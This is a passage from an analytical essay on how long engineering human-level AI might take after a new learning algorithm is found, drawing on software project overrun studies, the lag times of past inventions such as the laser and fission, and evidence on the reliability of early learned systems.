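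Byrnes's reply would fail if the new algorithm could not run much faster than a person, for example because communication between chips slowed it down, and copies of it also could not usefully combine what they learned. If only one of these problems arose, engineers could work around it.

The reply would also fail if a machine could get the experience it needs only in the physical world. Byrnes considers one that must spend tens of thousands of hours handling objects with a robot body and talking to people before it reaches human level. Thirty thousand hours is nearly three and a half years without a break, and faster chips could not shorten it. He thinks this case highly unlikely, and expects videos, books and virtual environments to supply nearly all the training, with a little real-world practice at the end. His evidence is that people who have spent their lives in the real world learn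 to move around in virtual reality very quickly. This assumes that skills transfer equally well from virtual environments to the real world.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan sees a limit that is harder to overcome. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation with Cotra, he argues that AI systems can learn to handle unusual cases, but often only by doing real tasks inside real organisations. A system learning to close a company's annual accounts, for instance, gets one real attempt a year at each company. Cotra asks whether systems might learn so well from games, code and other simulations that they need little practice on the job. If they can't, the delay comes mostly in the last stage, reliable use. A company could train a very capable system in months and then spend years finding out how well it handles real accounts.

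### How many full training runs

A single run of 140 days would be a small part of the delay, but engineers might need several. Byrnes guesses that they would need one or two full-length runs, along with many smaller experiments. He believes that OpenAI trained GPT-3, its large language model of 2020, at full size only once, after extrapolating the settings from smaller models. If a run went wrong, engineers might be able to repair the partly trained system and continue from there.

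Extrapolation works for language models because their errors fall in a regular way as the models grow. In January 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published curves that predicted a language model's performance from its size, its data and the computing used to train it, so engineers could use small models to estimate how larger ones would perform. A new learning algorithm would need its own curves, and might not have any as regular. If engineers can test a setting only by training the system all the way to adult-level ability, five attempts in a row take 700 days at Byrnes's speed, or six years at the slower speed calculated from AlphaStar's 44 days.

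Running training attempts in parallel would help, and Byrnes gives a reason to think companies could afford it. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, he estimates that taking a human from birth to competent engineer at age 20 uses about 20 times as much computing as one year of that engineer's work. For systems like today's, he cites a claim by the analyst Holden Karnofsky that the ratio may be several hundred million. If a brain-like system has the human ratio, any company that can run 20 artificial engineers for a year can afford to train a new one from scratch. But engineers choose each new experiment partly from the results of the last, so they would still have to wait for those results even if they had more money.

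Byrnes considers it plausible that training would add less than five years altogether. Adding the three to six years for the tools gives up to eleven years, slightly more than his total of under ten. But the stages would overlap, since engineers can run small trainings while they are still writing the tools. The more recent estimate of a "couple years" would require engineers to finish the tools in about the three years at the low end of his 2021 range, or less, and a full-length run to succeed almost at once.

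### From published method to product

The development of language models can be used to check these figures, because the publication and release dates are known. In June 2017 Ashish Vaswani and colleagues at Google published *Attention Is All You Need*, which introduced the Transformer, a network design in which each word of a passage can draw directly on the others. They already had a working implementation, and had trained their larger translation model in three and a half days on eight chips. OpenAI released its first GPT model, based on the same design, a year later. GPT-3 followed in May 2020, almost three years after the paper, and ChatGPT in November 2022, nearly five and a half years after it.

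GPT-3 could write fluent text, but it was awkward to use because it had learned to continue documents rather than answer people. OpenAI spent part of the next two and a half years correcting this by hiring people to write good answers and rank the model's attempts, then training the model on the results. In early 2022, Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI reported that people preferred answers from a small model trained this way to answers from GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. A shortage of computing power was therefore no longer the main obstacle. Engineering also accounted for only part of the delay, since the model underneath ChatGPT finished its main training early in 2022 and OpenAI didn't release the chat service until the end of November.

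These intervals fit Byrnes's range of three to six years better than his later figure. They also come from a favourable case, because the Transformer ran well on existing chips, which was partly why its designers chose it. It was a new network design trained with an existing learning algorithm, backpropagation. On the other hand, few people in 2017 expected a translation model to lead to anything like ChatGPT, so OpenAI and its rivals put far less money and effort into the first few years than they would into a method that clearly led to human-level AI.

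Reasoning models show how fast companies can move when they already know that a method works. These are language models that write out a long series of intermediate steps before they answer. OpenAI released the first prominent one, o1-preview, on 12 September 2024 and kept most of the training method secret. The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model of comparable ability, 130 days later, on 20 January 2025. It also published its method, which relied heavily on rewarding the model for correct final answers to mathematics and programming problems. Google had released an experimental reasoning model in December, and Anthropic released one in February.

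Four months is far less than the time the method took to develop. Reuters reported on the OpenAI project behind it in November 2023, ten months before o1-preview appeared. DeepSeek also started with a strong language model, so it needed to add only the last part of the training. The case supports Byrnes's claim that an existing workforce can turn to a new method very quickly. But a new learning algorithm of the kind he assumes would come without a trained model to build on, and the first company to use it could not be sure it would work.

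Programming agents are a more recent and slower case. An agent is a language model that acts as well as writes, for instance by running a program, reading the error message and trying again. Shunyu Yao and colleagues published a simple method for alternating reasoning and action in October 2022. By March 2023 anyone could download AutoGPT, a program that let a language model pursue a goal through many steps, though it often got stuck repeating them. Anthropic released a preview of Claude Code, an agent for programmers, in February 2025. By early 2026 some experienced programmers had largely stopped reading their own code and left agents to write and change it. Yao and colleagues already had a working implementation when they published, but reaching that level of everyday use took more than three years.

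During those three years, developers improved the models and trained them on large amounts of data and many programming-specific practice tasks. If a brain-like system needed the same preparation for law, accounting and every other occupation, the engineering stage would last much longer than a couple of years. Byrnes expects it to need no such preparation, because a person can learn a new trade without anyone redesigning the brain, and he thinks a machine with a similar learning algorithm could do the same. His short estimate depends on this assumption at least as much as on the speed of the chips.

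## What past software projects show about schedules

Byrnes's estimates of three to six years for the tools and a couple of years for the whole engineering stage are forecasts for a project that nobody has started. People forecast badly even when they know the work well. In the 1970s the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and some colleagues were writing a school curriculum on decision making, and each wrote down a guess of how long the rest would take, ranging from eighteen months to two and a half years. Kahneman then asked the group's curriculum expert how other groups had fared. He recalled that about 40% had given up and the rest had needed seven to ten years, although his own guess a few minutes earlier had been as short as everyone else's. The group finished eight years later.

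### The planning fallacy and reference classes

Kahneman and Amos Tversky called this error the planning fallacy. People underestimate how long a task will take even when they know that similar tasks have overrun. They list the steps of their own plan, imagine each going roughly as intended, and add up the times, an approach psychologists call the inside view. *Double Whammy* (Budzier and Flyvbjerg, 2013) summarises the early research, which found that experts and laypeople make similar mistakes because both neglect the record of past cases. Planners who believe their project is unique are especially likely to neglect that record.

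Reference-class forecasting bases a new project's schedule on the record of comparable past projects. The forecaster looks up how their results differed from their plans and adjusts the new plan by the same amount. If half of them took at least 30% longer than planned, a manager who wants an even chance of meeting the deadline adds 30% to the planned time. Such techniques have become mandatory for big public projects in the UK and Denmark, according to *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier than You Think* (Flyvbjerg and Budzier, 2011).

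Choosing a reference class for human-level AI is hard because nobody has built it before, whereas the builder of a suburban railway can look at how long other suburban railways took. People who defend premise 2 usually choose software projects, which have a reputation for running late.

### OS/360 and the limits of adding people

OS/360, the operating system that IBM wrote for its System/360 computers in the 1960s, did a lot to create that reputation. Fred Brooks managed the project in 1964 and 1965 and later analysed it in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975). More than 1,000 people worked on it at its peak, and he estimates that it took about 5,000 person-years from 1963 to 1966. The system came out late, used more memory than planned, cost several times the estimate and did not perform very well until several releases later.

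Brooks thought managers misjudged testing more than any other part of the work. He allotted a third of the schedule to planning, a sixth to writing code, and half to testing, split evenly between testing the components and early versions of the system and testing the complete system. Few of the projects he examined had scheduled half their time for testing, but most ended up spending that much on it. Many kept to their schedule until system testing began, so their managers learned of the delay just before the delivery date. Brooks adds that the planning third is too short to include research into totally new techniques, which Byrnes's estimate also leaves out.

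Brooks also estimates that generalising, testing and documenting a program so that people other than its author can rely on it triples its cost, and that making it work as part of a larger system triples the cost again. By this rule of thumb, the first Go program that plays on one laptop accounts for about a ninth of the cost of the finished product.

When a project falls behind, managers usually want to hire. Brooks's law, which Brooks calls an outrageous oversimplification, is that "adding manpower to a late software project makes it later". In his example, three people plan to do twelve person-months of work in four months, but the first month's work takes them two. If they underestimated only that work, nine person-months remain with two months left, so the manager adds two people. One of the original three spends the third month training them, which leaves two people working. At the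 end of that month, at least seven person-months of work remain, plus any extra work from dividing the job among five people instead of three and testing more pieces together. Brooks concludes that the product is just as late as if nobody had joined.

Larger teams also have more pairs of people who may need to keep each other informed. A team of n people has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so ten people form 45 and a thousand form 499,500. Adding people does not speed up tasks that must be done in sequence, and Brooks puts much of debugging in this group.

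Brooks's law limits how much a rich company could shorten the engineering stage by hiring more engineers. Byrnes expects the existing workforce to switch quickly to working on a new algorithm, and it probably could if the engineers worked on separate things, such as chips at one company and software libraries at another. They would help much less on a single program that was already late.

### How large the overruns are

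OS/360 was a single enormous project, so it can't show how common overruns are. *A Review of Surveys on Software Effort Estimation*, by Moløkken and Jørgensen, covered ten surveys published between 1984 and 2002. It found that 60–80% of projects exceeded their planned effort or schedule. The average overrun was 30–40%. Most companies based their estimates on the judgement of experienced staff, and the review found no evidence that formal estimation models were more accurate.

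The Standish Group, a consultancy, published better-known and far more alarming figures in its 1994 CHAOS report, according to which only 16% of software projects succeeded and cost overruns averaged 189%. Most academic papers that mention a software crisis cite this report, according to a column in Communications of the ACM. Standish counted a project as a success only if it met its original forecasts of time, cost and functions, so a company could raise its success rate by forecasting more cautiously.

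In *The Rise and Fall of the Chaos Report Figures* (2010), Laurenz Eveleens and Chris Verhoef applied the Standish definitions to 5,457 forecasts of 1,211 real projects and found that the results did not reflect how well the organisations forecast. Eveleens's 2009 talk of the same name gives three examples. One organisation's cost forecasts were off by a median of 233%, yet 67% of its projects counted as successes because managers added large safety margins. Another was off by only 12%, and 59% of its projects counted as successes. A third tended to promise early finishes, and only 5.8% of its projects counted as successes even though its duration forecasts were off by just 21%.

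The 189% figure is no more reliable. Jørgensen and Moløkken, in *How Large Are Software Cost Overruns?*, found that Standish had described it in three inconsistent ways, one of which implies an overrun of 89%. Standish would not explain its method to them, and it wrote in its account of the survey that it had asked executives for "failure stories". In three peer-reviewed surveys from 1984 to 1992, the average overrun was 33% or 34%.

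A minority of IT projects exceed their plans by far more than the average. Flyvbjerg and Budzier compared plans and results for 1,471 IT projects, 92% of them from public agencies and 83% from the United States. The average cost overrun was 27%, but one project in six was what they call a black swan, with an average cost overrun of 200% and a schedule overrun of almost 70%. The clothing company Levi Strauss proposed a budget of less than $5 million to replace its computer systems. Then Walmart, a major customer, required the new system to connect with its own. During the switchover in 2008, Levi Strauss had to close its three American distribution centres for a week and took a charge of $192.5 million against earnings.

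Budzier and Flyvbjerg's sample has some weaknesses. They explain that 1,180 of the projects came from US federal budget forms and 149 from the reports of government auditors, who may be more likely to examine a project in trouble. Only 20 of the about 200 private organisations the researchers approached took part.

*The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) gives a similar picture from a larger sample of 5,392 projects, completed between 2002 and 2014, before AI tools wrote much code. Among the 4,677 projects whose planned and actual costs could be compared, the median project cost about as much as planned, while the mean was 1.8 times the plan. A few extreme cases account for the gap. The worst was a small customisation job budgeted at $1,500 that cost $425,000. Above twice the planned cost, the overruns follow a power law, a distribution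 in which huge values are rare but much more common than a bell curve would predict. The overruns did not change significantly over the thirteen years.

### A three-year plan

These studies focus on cost, while premise 2 is about time. There are fewer figures for schedules, but enough for an example. Suppose a company expects the engineering stage to take three years.

The typical public-sector project in *Overspend?* (2013) cost what its planners expected but took 24% longer. At that rate, the company would need 3.7 years. Budzier and Flyvbjerg report an average schedule overrun of 55% among the 1,471 projects, which would mean nearly 4.7 years for the company. The black swans overran their schedules by an average of 68%, which would mean about five years. Their average is only slightly higher because the researchers selected them for their cost, so some of the most delayed projects may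 not be among them.

Flyvbjerg and colleagues provide a way to estimate the worst delays. They had planned and actual durations for 962 projects, and fitted a power law with an exponent of 3.3 to those that took more than 1.08 times as long as planned. Under that law, the share of these late projects that take more than x times as long as planned is

share = (x ÷ 1.08)^−2.3

For a share of one half, x is 1.46. For one tenth it is 2.94, and for one hundredth it is 8.

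| Case | Actual time ÷ planned time | Length of a three-year plan |
|---|---|---|
| Typical public-sector project | 1.24 | 3.7 years |
| Average of 1,471 projects | 1.55 | 4.7 years |
| Black swans, selected by cost | 1.68 | 5.0 years |
| Median late project | 1.46 | 4.4 years |
| Slowest tenth of late projects | 2.94 or more | 8.8 years or more |
| Slowest hundredth of late projects | 8 or more | 24 years or more |

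The last three rows cover only projects that finished at least 8% late, so the delays they show are rarer among projects in general. The final row is also weak evidence because it represents a hundredth of 962 projects, which is fewer than ten. A sensible forecast for the three-year plan would be four to five years, with a modest chance of nine or more.

If Byrnes's "couple years" is a plan of the same kind, it becomes about three years at the average overrun, about six at the slowest tenth, and sixteen in the most extreme row. The usual software delays alone therefore don't justify expecting decades of engineering.

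It would be a mistake to apply these multipliers to the seven years between AlexNet and GPT-2, because that is how long the progress actually took, including whatever went wrong. The planning fallacy could have affected Byrnes's decision to shorten that period to three to six years.

### Whether AI development belongs in this class

The case for using software projects as the reference class is strongest where many parts have to work together. Flyvbjerg and colleagues suspect that dependencies between parts cause extreme overruns, and they built a simulation to see whether they could. Each simulated project had 300 components, about half of them unconnected to any other and one connected to 75 others. The program gave one random component an overrun, passed it on to every connected component, and repeated this from those components until no connections were left. Over 5,000 runs, the total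 overruns followed a power law much like the one found in real projects. The simulation assumes that a problem spreads at full strength, and the researchers did not test the mechanism on real projects.

A single failure can similarly stop a large training run, because thousands of chips have to finish each step together. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 language model on 16,384 chips, it counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. Automatic recovery handled nearly all of them, and the chips still spent more than 90% of the time on useful training. Engineers working with an unfamiliar algorithm might have to build that kind of automatic recovery again.

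Size is a weaker reason to expect trouble than Brooks's book suggests. He believed that large programming projects have different problems from small ones because managers have to divide the work among so many people. When Flyvbjerg and colleagues split their projects into three groups by planned cost, they found no significant difference between the groups in how extreme overruns were distributed. But half of the projects had budgets below about $700,000, so the result may not extend to an effort costing billions.

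Plans are less reliable for new kinds of projects. A company installing its tenth payroll system can learn from the previous nine, but the first team to build a brain-like AI would have no earlier examples and might not even know which tasks to schedule.

The learning algorithm itself fits the class of past software projects poorly because it may be a very small program. Andrej Karpathy's nanoGPT, a free program for training language models, can reproduce the smallest version of GPT-2 with two files of about 300 lines each. A business system needs separate code for invoices and shipping, and programmers have to connect the two, but a language model learns all its subjects in training. Karpathy's program is short partly because it relies on the PyTorch library, which took many people years to write. If a new algorithm needed its own libraries, writing them would be much more like an ordinary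 software project.

Training can also run late. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2024 that OpenAI had been working on a successor to GPT-4 for more than eighteen months and had completed at least two long training runs, each with disappointing results. Microsoft had expected the model around mid-2024. The causes of this delay differ from those in the IT surveys, so there is little reason to expect the same percentage overruns.

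Many of the projects in the surveys had to deliver a system the client had specified in advance. AI developers have more freedom, because they can change direction when an experiment fails and release whatever works. Moløkken and Jørgensen compared flexible and sequential methods in 42 Norwegian projects. In the figures that Flyvbjerg and colleagues reproduce, projects with flexible methods exceeded their planned effort by 9% on average, and those with sequential methods by 29%. Their average schedule overruns were much closer, at 10% and 15%, so flexibility may save more work than time. A company can also sell a weaker system in the meantime, but it still has to finish the rest of the work to build human-level AI.

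Competition for contracts makes some overruns larger. An article on estimation at InfoQ explains that clients who choose the cheapest bid tend to pick a supplier who has underestimated the work. The article reports no such tendency when companies develop software in-house, as the leading AI companies do with their models. These AI companies may still promise early dates to please investors.

Flyvbjerg and colleagues left cancelled projects out of their averages because organisations seldom record those projects' final performance, and they note that including them would make the results look worse. An abandoned project has no completion date to average, but it shows that the work was harder than somebody expected. However, one company's failure would not stop others from trying to build human-level AI. When human-level AI arrives depends on the first team to succeed, and the fastest of several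 teams will usually beat the average, though by less if they are all stuck on the same problem.

An overrun also depends on the plan as much as on the work. Suppose two companies each need five years to build the same system. One planned for two years and overruns by 150%, while the other planned for six and finishes early. Someone who saw only those percentages would think the first job was much harder. The surveys are therefore useful for correcting an existing forecast but not for making one. A better way to find out how long such work takes is to look at inventions with known start and end dates, regardless of what anyone planned.

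## How long earlier inventions took from theory to working device

The table below gives dates for seven inventions that followed a theory or a key discovery. A device counts as working if it showed that the principle held, even if nobody had a use for it. One essay from The Roots of Progress, a blog on the history of technology, uses "invention" only for practical versions and calls the rest demos or prototypes. By that standard, Edison's laboratory invented the light bulb, because earlier bulbs cost too much or burned out too soon.

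| Invention | Idea | First working device | First useful one | Years from idea to working / useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laser | Schawlow and Townes's paper, December 1958 | Maiman's ruby laser, May 1960 | Eye surgery, late 1961 | 1½ / 3 |
| Nuclear fission | Hahn and Strassmann's experiment, December 1938 | Chicago reactor, December 1942 | Atomic bomb, July 1945 | 4 / 6½ |
| Penicillin | Fleming's mould, 1928 | Cure of infected mice, 1940 | Cure of patients, 1942 | 12 / 14 |
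| Transistor | Lilienfeld's patent application, 1925 | Bell Labs device, December 1947 | Hearing aid, December 1952 | 22 / 27 |
| Powered flight | Cayley's paper, 1809 | Wright Flyer, December 1903 | US Army aircraft, 1909 | 94 / 100 |
| Quantum computer | Feynman's lecture, 1981 | Machines with two quantum bits, 1998 | None that physicists agree on | 17 / 45 so far |
| Controlled fusion | Thomson and Blackman's patent application, 1946 | National Ignition Facility, December 2022 | None | 76 / 80 so far |

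The bomb was useful only in the sense that it did what the people who ordered it wanted. The fusion entry also needs a qualification, because although a fuel capsule at the National Ignition Facility in California released 3.15 megajoules after lasers delivered 2.05 megajoules to it, the lasers drew about 300 megajoules from the grid.

### Why the lags differ so much

Physicists could plan the first reactor because whether it would work depended on a number they could measure. Each fission frees neutrons that may split further atoms, and k is the average number of new fissions that one fission causes. One fission therefore leads to kⁿ fissions in the nth generation. If k is 1.01, the reaction grows about 21,000-fold in a thousand generations, while if k is 0.99, it dies away. Enrico Fermi's group tested about thirty smaller stacks of uranium and graphite before they built the full reactor,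 so they knew roughly how large it had to be.

Arthur Schawlow and Charles Townes likewise explained that a laser needed a material with more excited atoms than unexcited ones, placed between two mirrors so that light gains more on each pass than it loses. They did not settle which material would work best. Theodore Maiman's winning design used a small ruby rod with silvered ends and a flash lamp. Rick Korzekwa (2022), in *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, writes that Maiman's rivals pursued designs with clearer practical value that were much harder to get right, and that few researchers expected Maiman's design to work.

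George Cayley saw that an aeroplane should have fixed wings for lift and a separate source of thrust, but he had no light engine and no good way to keep the machine level. Julius Lilienfeld's transistor did not work until purer materials were available and physicists had explained why electrons trapped at a crystal's surface interfered with it.

Fusion researchers have had a precise target since the 1950s. For a reactor that burns deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, and holds them with magnets, it is roughly

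density × temperature × confinement time = 3 × 10²¹ keV·s/m³

where confinement time measures how long the hot gas keeps its heat. They did not know which machine would reach the target, because the gas is turbulent and loses heat in ways they could discover only by building machines. In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that someone would control fusion within two decades. Releasing the same energy all at once was far easier. Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found a workable design for a hydrogen bomb in early 1951, and the United States exploded one in November 1952.

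Quantum computing is difficult because so many operations must all succeed. If each one fails once in a thousand times, a calculation with 1,000 operations succeeds with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. One with 10,000 operations succeeds about once in 22,000 attempts, and some of the most valuable calculations need billions. Engineers can correct errors by storing each reliable quantum bit, or qubit, in many physical ones. Craig Gidney at Google estimated in 2025 that breaking a widely used form of encryption would take somewhat under a million imperfect qubits. Google's Willow processor, announced in December 2024, has 105 qubits.

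Money shortened the lag for fission. Katja Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, puts the cost of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, at around $23 billion in 2018 dollars. Money did less for flight. Samuel Langley spent $50,000 of US government money on an aeroplane that fell into the Potomac River. Nine days later, the Wright brothers flew one that had cost them, by their own account, under $1,000. The brothers had tested about 200 small wing shapes in a home-made wind tunnel and made at least 700 glides in the autumn of 1902, while Langley launched his full-sized machine twice. Fusion researchers get even fewer attempts at full scale. The partners in ITER, a giant experimental reactor in France, agreed to build it in 2006, and research is due to start in 2034 under the schedule its managers announced in 2024.

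Part of a lag may also be time when hardly anyone was working on the invention. Korzekwa attributes about ten years of penicillin's delay largely to scepticism and misunderstanding about its chemistry and its value as a drug. Nobody today would neglect a promising route to human-level AI for that long if they recognised its promise.

A full specification of the kind of learning algorithm Byrnes imagines would put engineers closer to Maiman's position than to the fusion researchers', because it would settle most of the design. But results from small networks might not carry over to large ones. Fusion researchers could heat gas in small machines, but they learned how the heat escaped only as they built bigger ones. If a new algorithm's problems also appeared only at larger scales, the engineering could take decades even though the theory looked complete.

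### Studies of larger samples

Seven famous inventions can illustrate what causes delays, but they can't give a typical lag. The textbook chapter *How Is Science Done?* lists 18 innovations, with lags ranging from one month for X-rays in medicine to 56 years for photography. The median works out at 15½ years, but the list, which includes roll-on deodorant, gives no selection criteria.

In a 2008 paper in *Science*, Despina Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues collected medical treatments that were claimed to be effective between 1990 and 2004 in at least one study with 1,000 or more citations. For each treatment, they found the earliest publication or patent on how to prepare or isolate it, and counted the years from then to the highly cited study. The median lag was 24 years, and the middle half of the lags ran from 14 to 44 years, according to the results quoted in Science-Based Medicine's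 *The life cycle of translational research*. Counting from the first substance of the same type raised the median to 27 years.

The sample contained only 32 treatments. A blogger in *The Long and Winding Road(map)* (2008) objects that the citation rule favours common, high-profile diseases and leaves out successes such as bone marrow transplants and antibody drugs for cancer. The lags also include long periods when nobody was developing the treatment. Vitamin E, for example, had been available for decades before researchers claimed in an influential study that it greatly improved survival. The median lag was 44 years for treatments where later research contradicted or weakened the original claims, against 17 for the others.

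Engineers training an AI system would not have to follow patients for years to see whether a change worked. *The answer is 17 years, what is the question* (Morris, Wooding and Grant, 2011), a review of 23 papers on medical delays, lists one estimate of 7.5 years for the time from clinical testing to marketing approval alone. But a median lag describes only ideas that succeeded. The *Science* paper cites an earlier count of 101 very promising claims in leading basic-science journals from 1979 to 1983, only five of which had led to a licensed treatment by 2003.

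Morris and colleagues found few of the 23 papers comparable because they measured delays between different start and end points. Three teams each arrived at 17 years while measuring different parts of the process. One of these teams had added up delays from separate studies, and because one of those studies gave a range, the total could have been anything from 17 to 23 years.

The economist Edwin Mansfield's estimate is closer to the question in premise 2, since it covers manufactured products and processes as well as drugs. He asked American companies about innovations they had brought to market between 1975 and 1985, and found that these reached commercial use an average of about seven years after the academic research behind them. But he counted only research from the preceding fifteen years, so his method excluded any longer lags.

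Lags become much longer when the end point is widespread use. *How long does innovation and commercialisation in the energy sectors take?* (Gross, Hanna and colleagues, 2018) followed 13 successful technologies, including the car and the mobile phone, from invention to widespread commercial use and found lags of 20 to almost 70 years. Much of that time went on building factories and finding customers. The study supports the claim that technologies spread slowly, which is compatible with the first working device arriving early.

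The Roots of Progress' *When should we be surprised that an invention took “so long”?* treats a wait of several decades as normal for inventions of the 18th and 19th centuries, and many years as normal for recent ones. A problem similar to flight, which took 94 years, would therefore probably take less time now.

### Sudden jumps and poor first versions

A long lag can still end abruptly. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially revised in 2020) looked for sudden jumps in 38 technological trends, such as building height and the speed of crossing the Atlantic. It measured each jump by how many years early it came. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. A new device that reaches 800 delivers 100 years of progress in five, so it is 95 years early.

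The researchers found ten events that clearly put a trend more than a century ahead, and 12 of the 38 trends (32%) contained at least one such jump. They had picked trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so 32% is at best an upper limit for technology in general. Neither of the two AI trends showed a large jump. Chess programs improved smoothly, and AlexNet was only a few years ahead of earlier results in its image-recognition contest, though only two years of earlier results were available for comparison.

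The result also depends on the measure. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the past trend in energy per unit of weight, but AI Impacts found no clear evidence that they made explosive power cheaper.

Grace's account of the first non-stop transatlantic flight shows how gradual engineering can produce a sudden jump. The Wright Flyer's top speed was about 30 miles an hour, roughly what the fastest liners averaged a few years later, but it could fly only hundreds of feet. Engineers improved the speed and range of aircraft for sixteen years without affecting the Atlantic record. When John Alcock and Arthur Brown crossed in 1919, they averaged about four times the speed of the record-holding liner. Anyone who watched only the Atlantic record would have missed the slow progress, and premise 4a has to exclude that possibility for AI.

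Alcock and Brown's flight ended in a crash landing in Ireland, and Korzekwa writes that the first version of a new device is "almost always terrible". The first steamship to cross the Atlantic was slower than a fast sailing ship. The first transatlantic telegraph cable took a whole day to send a short message and failed completely after three weeks. He thinks this happens because people trying to reach a milestone concentrate on the one quality it requires and sacrifice the others, as when engineers give up a bomber's load to increase its range.

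He bases this on his impression, not a statistical study, and thinks there is a roughly 50% chance that at least one of his four proposed patterns is mostly wrong. His clearest exception is the atomic bomb. The Manhattan Project had to produce a usable weapon quickly, in secret and with very scarce materials, so its engineers solved many of the practical problems before they tested anything. An AI company with similar reasons for secrecy could do the same, and outsiders would never see the terrible version.

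### When the clock starts

The lag for nuclear energy can vary sixfold depending on the start date. The fission row in the table starts in 1938, six and a half years before the bomb. *How Is Science Done?* starts in 1919, when Ernest Rutherford reported the first artificial nuclear reaction, and gets 26 years. Counting from 1933, when Leo Szilard thought of a chain reaction, gives 12 years, and counting from 1905, when Einstein published the equivalence of mass and energy, gives 40.

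1938 is a good starting date for measuring engineering delay, because from then on physicists knew which process to exploit and could soon list what they still had to measure. But that date is much easier to choose with hindsight. In 1933 Rutherford called the idea of getting useful power from atoms "moonshine", although he knew as much about the nucleus as anyone alive.

Artificial intelligence has at least as many possible starting points. The table gives the time from each to ChatGPT, an example of a widely useful system, and to 2026, because nobody has yet built human-level AI.

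| Start | What researchers had | Years to ChatGPT (2022) | Years to 2026, without human-level AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1943 | A mathematical model of the neuron | 79 | 83 |
| 1986 | Backpropagation, in wide circulation | 36 | 40 |
| 2012 | AlexNet | 10 | 14 |
| 2017 | The Transformer | 5 | 9 |
| Still to come | The algorithm Byrnes expects | – | Not started |

In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks traces today's language models back to the 1943 model by Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts. A standard version of the artificial neuron followed in 1960, and he describes the result as "sixty years in the research making". He argues from this history that new ideas usually take ten to twenty years, and sometimes much longer, to reach a solid laboratory demonstration.

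1943 is too early a start for measuring engineering delay, though it is fair for a history of the research. McCulloch and Pitts showed what a network with fixed connections could compute, but they had no procedure for learning from data. Researchers spent part of the following decades looking for one, so those decades count towards the wait for a theory in premise 1.

If backpropagation and enough computing will lead to human-level AI, there is a good case for measuring the engineering delay from 1986. The delay is then forty years so far, though the long wait for faster chips is over. Measuring from 2012 or 2017 suits the narrower question of how quickly companies turned a method that plainly worked into products.

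If Byrnes is right, the delay between theory and working software has not begun, because nobody has published the missing algorithm. The eighty years since McCulloch and Pitts don't show that another long wait would follow its publication, because researchers spent part of that time looking for such an algorithm, and that search would then be over.

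## Whether early systems will be unreliable

According to Premise 3, the first human-level AI will work about as badly as the first transatlantic telegraph cable. The usual argument for this is Jaron Lanier's complaint that software breaks before it bends. In the manifesto that Edge published in 2000, he jokes that a Windows crash will probably save humanity from the superintelligent robots. He also says that software becomes more brittle as programs grow, because old code makes up more and more of a large program and programmers must handle many small incompatibilities between pieces that other people wrote for other purposes.

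Ray Kurzweil replied in 2001, in Edge's *ONE HALF AN ARGUMENT*, that intelligent machines would rely heavily on self-organising methods such as neural networks, which can grow more complex without the brittleness of explicitly programmed logic. Kurzweil also pointed to complex programs that rarely fail, such as those that land airliners or monitor patients in intensive care. But engineers test such programs exhaustively before anyone's life depends on them, so their reliability is poor evidence about early versions.

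Lanier largely agrees about learned systems. Lewis (2018) reports his view that software is brittle because its parts must follow communication protocols exactly, whereas pattern recognition "assumes the constant minor presence of errors and doesn't mind them".

Later experiments mostly support both men. In 2023 Elias Frantar and Dan Alistarh set at least half of the adjustable numbers in large language models to zero, choosing them carefully and adjusting the rest to compensate, and the models predicted text almost as well as before. No one would expect a tax program to run with half its lines deleted. But in 2024 Mengxia Yu and colleagues found that removing a single number, out of billions, could leave a language model unable to write coherent text.

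Living things have similar weak points. In *The Gory Antigora* (Cato Unbound, 2006), Lanier wrote that software is the only informational structure that breaks before it bends. In *Reply to Lanier* (Cato Unbound, 2006), the programmer Eric Raymond pointed out that a tiny mutation in one of the genes that lay out a fruit fly's body can have drastic effects.

### Faults that cause no crash

A learned system's tolerance of errors makes it harder to debug. A mistake in training code often makes the model slightly worse without causing a crash or warning, so the programmer may not notice it as they would a crash in an ordinary program.

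The taxi-fare program from earlier shows how this happens. Suppose every trip is 3 kilometres long and costs 6 euros, but a tenth of the distances come from a meter that records miles. Nobody converts them, so those trips enter the data as 1.86 instead of 3. Training runs normally, and w settles near 2.05 instead of 2, which makes every quote about 2.5% too high. A programmer who didn't already know the correct price would have no reason to look for a fault.

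Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's AI work on self-driving from 2017 to 2022, listed real mistakes of this kind in a 2019 guide to training neural networks. In one, a programmer adds mirror images of the training pictures but forgets to swap the labels "left" and "right". The network may still do well, because it can learn to recognise mirrored pictures and reverse its answers for them. In another, a programmer means to limit the size of each correction but limits the error score instead, so the network stops learning from unusual examples.

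The first of these shows why such mistakes can stay hidden for months. Training reduces a model's errors whatever their source, so it partly compensates for the programmer's mistakes. Engineers can detect the remaining loss in performance only if they know how well the model should have performed. Developers of language models can estimate this from curves that relate performance to model size and the amount of computing used in training, but the first team to use a new learning algorithm would have no such curves. Fred Brooks advised spending half the schedule on testing, but this is of limited help if nobody knows what result a correct program would give.

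This makes premise 3 more plausible for the brain-like AI that Byrnes expects, but also less damaging, because a system with a hidden fault usually still works.

### Training runs and services that went wrong

In 2022 Meta published OPT-175B, a language model about the size of GPT-3, together with the logbook its engineers kept during training. Training took about two months on 992 chips. Hardware failures forced the engineers to restart the run by hand at least 35 times, and they estimated that more than 70 further restarts happened automatically. When the model's error suddenly rose, they went back to a copy saved before the rise and continued training with smaller corrections.

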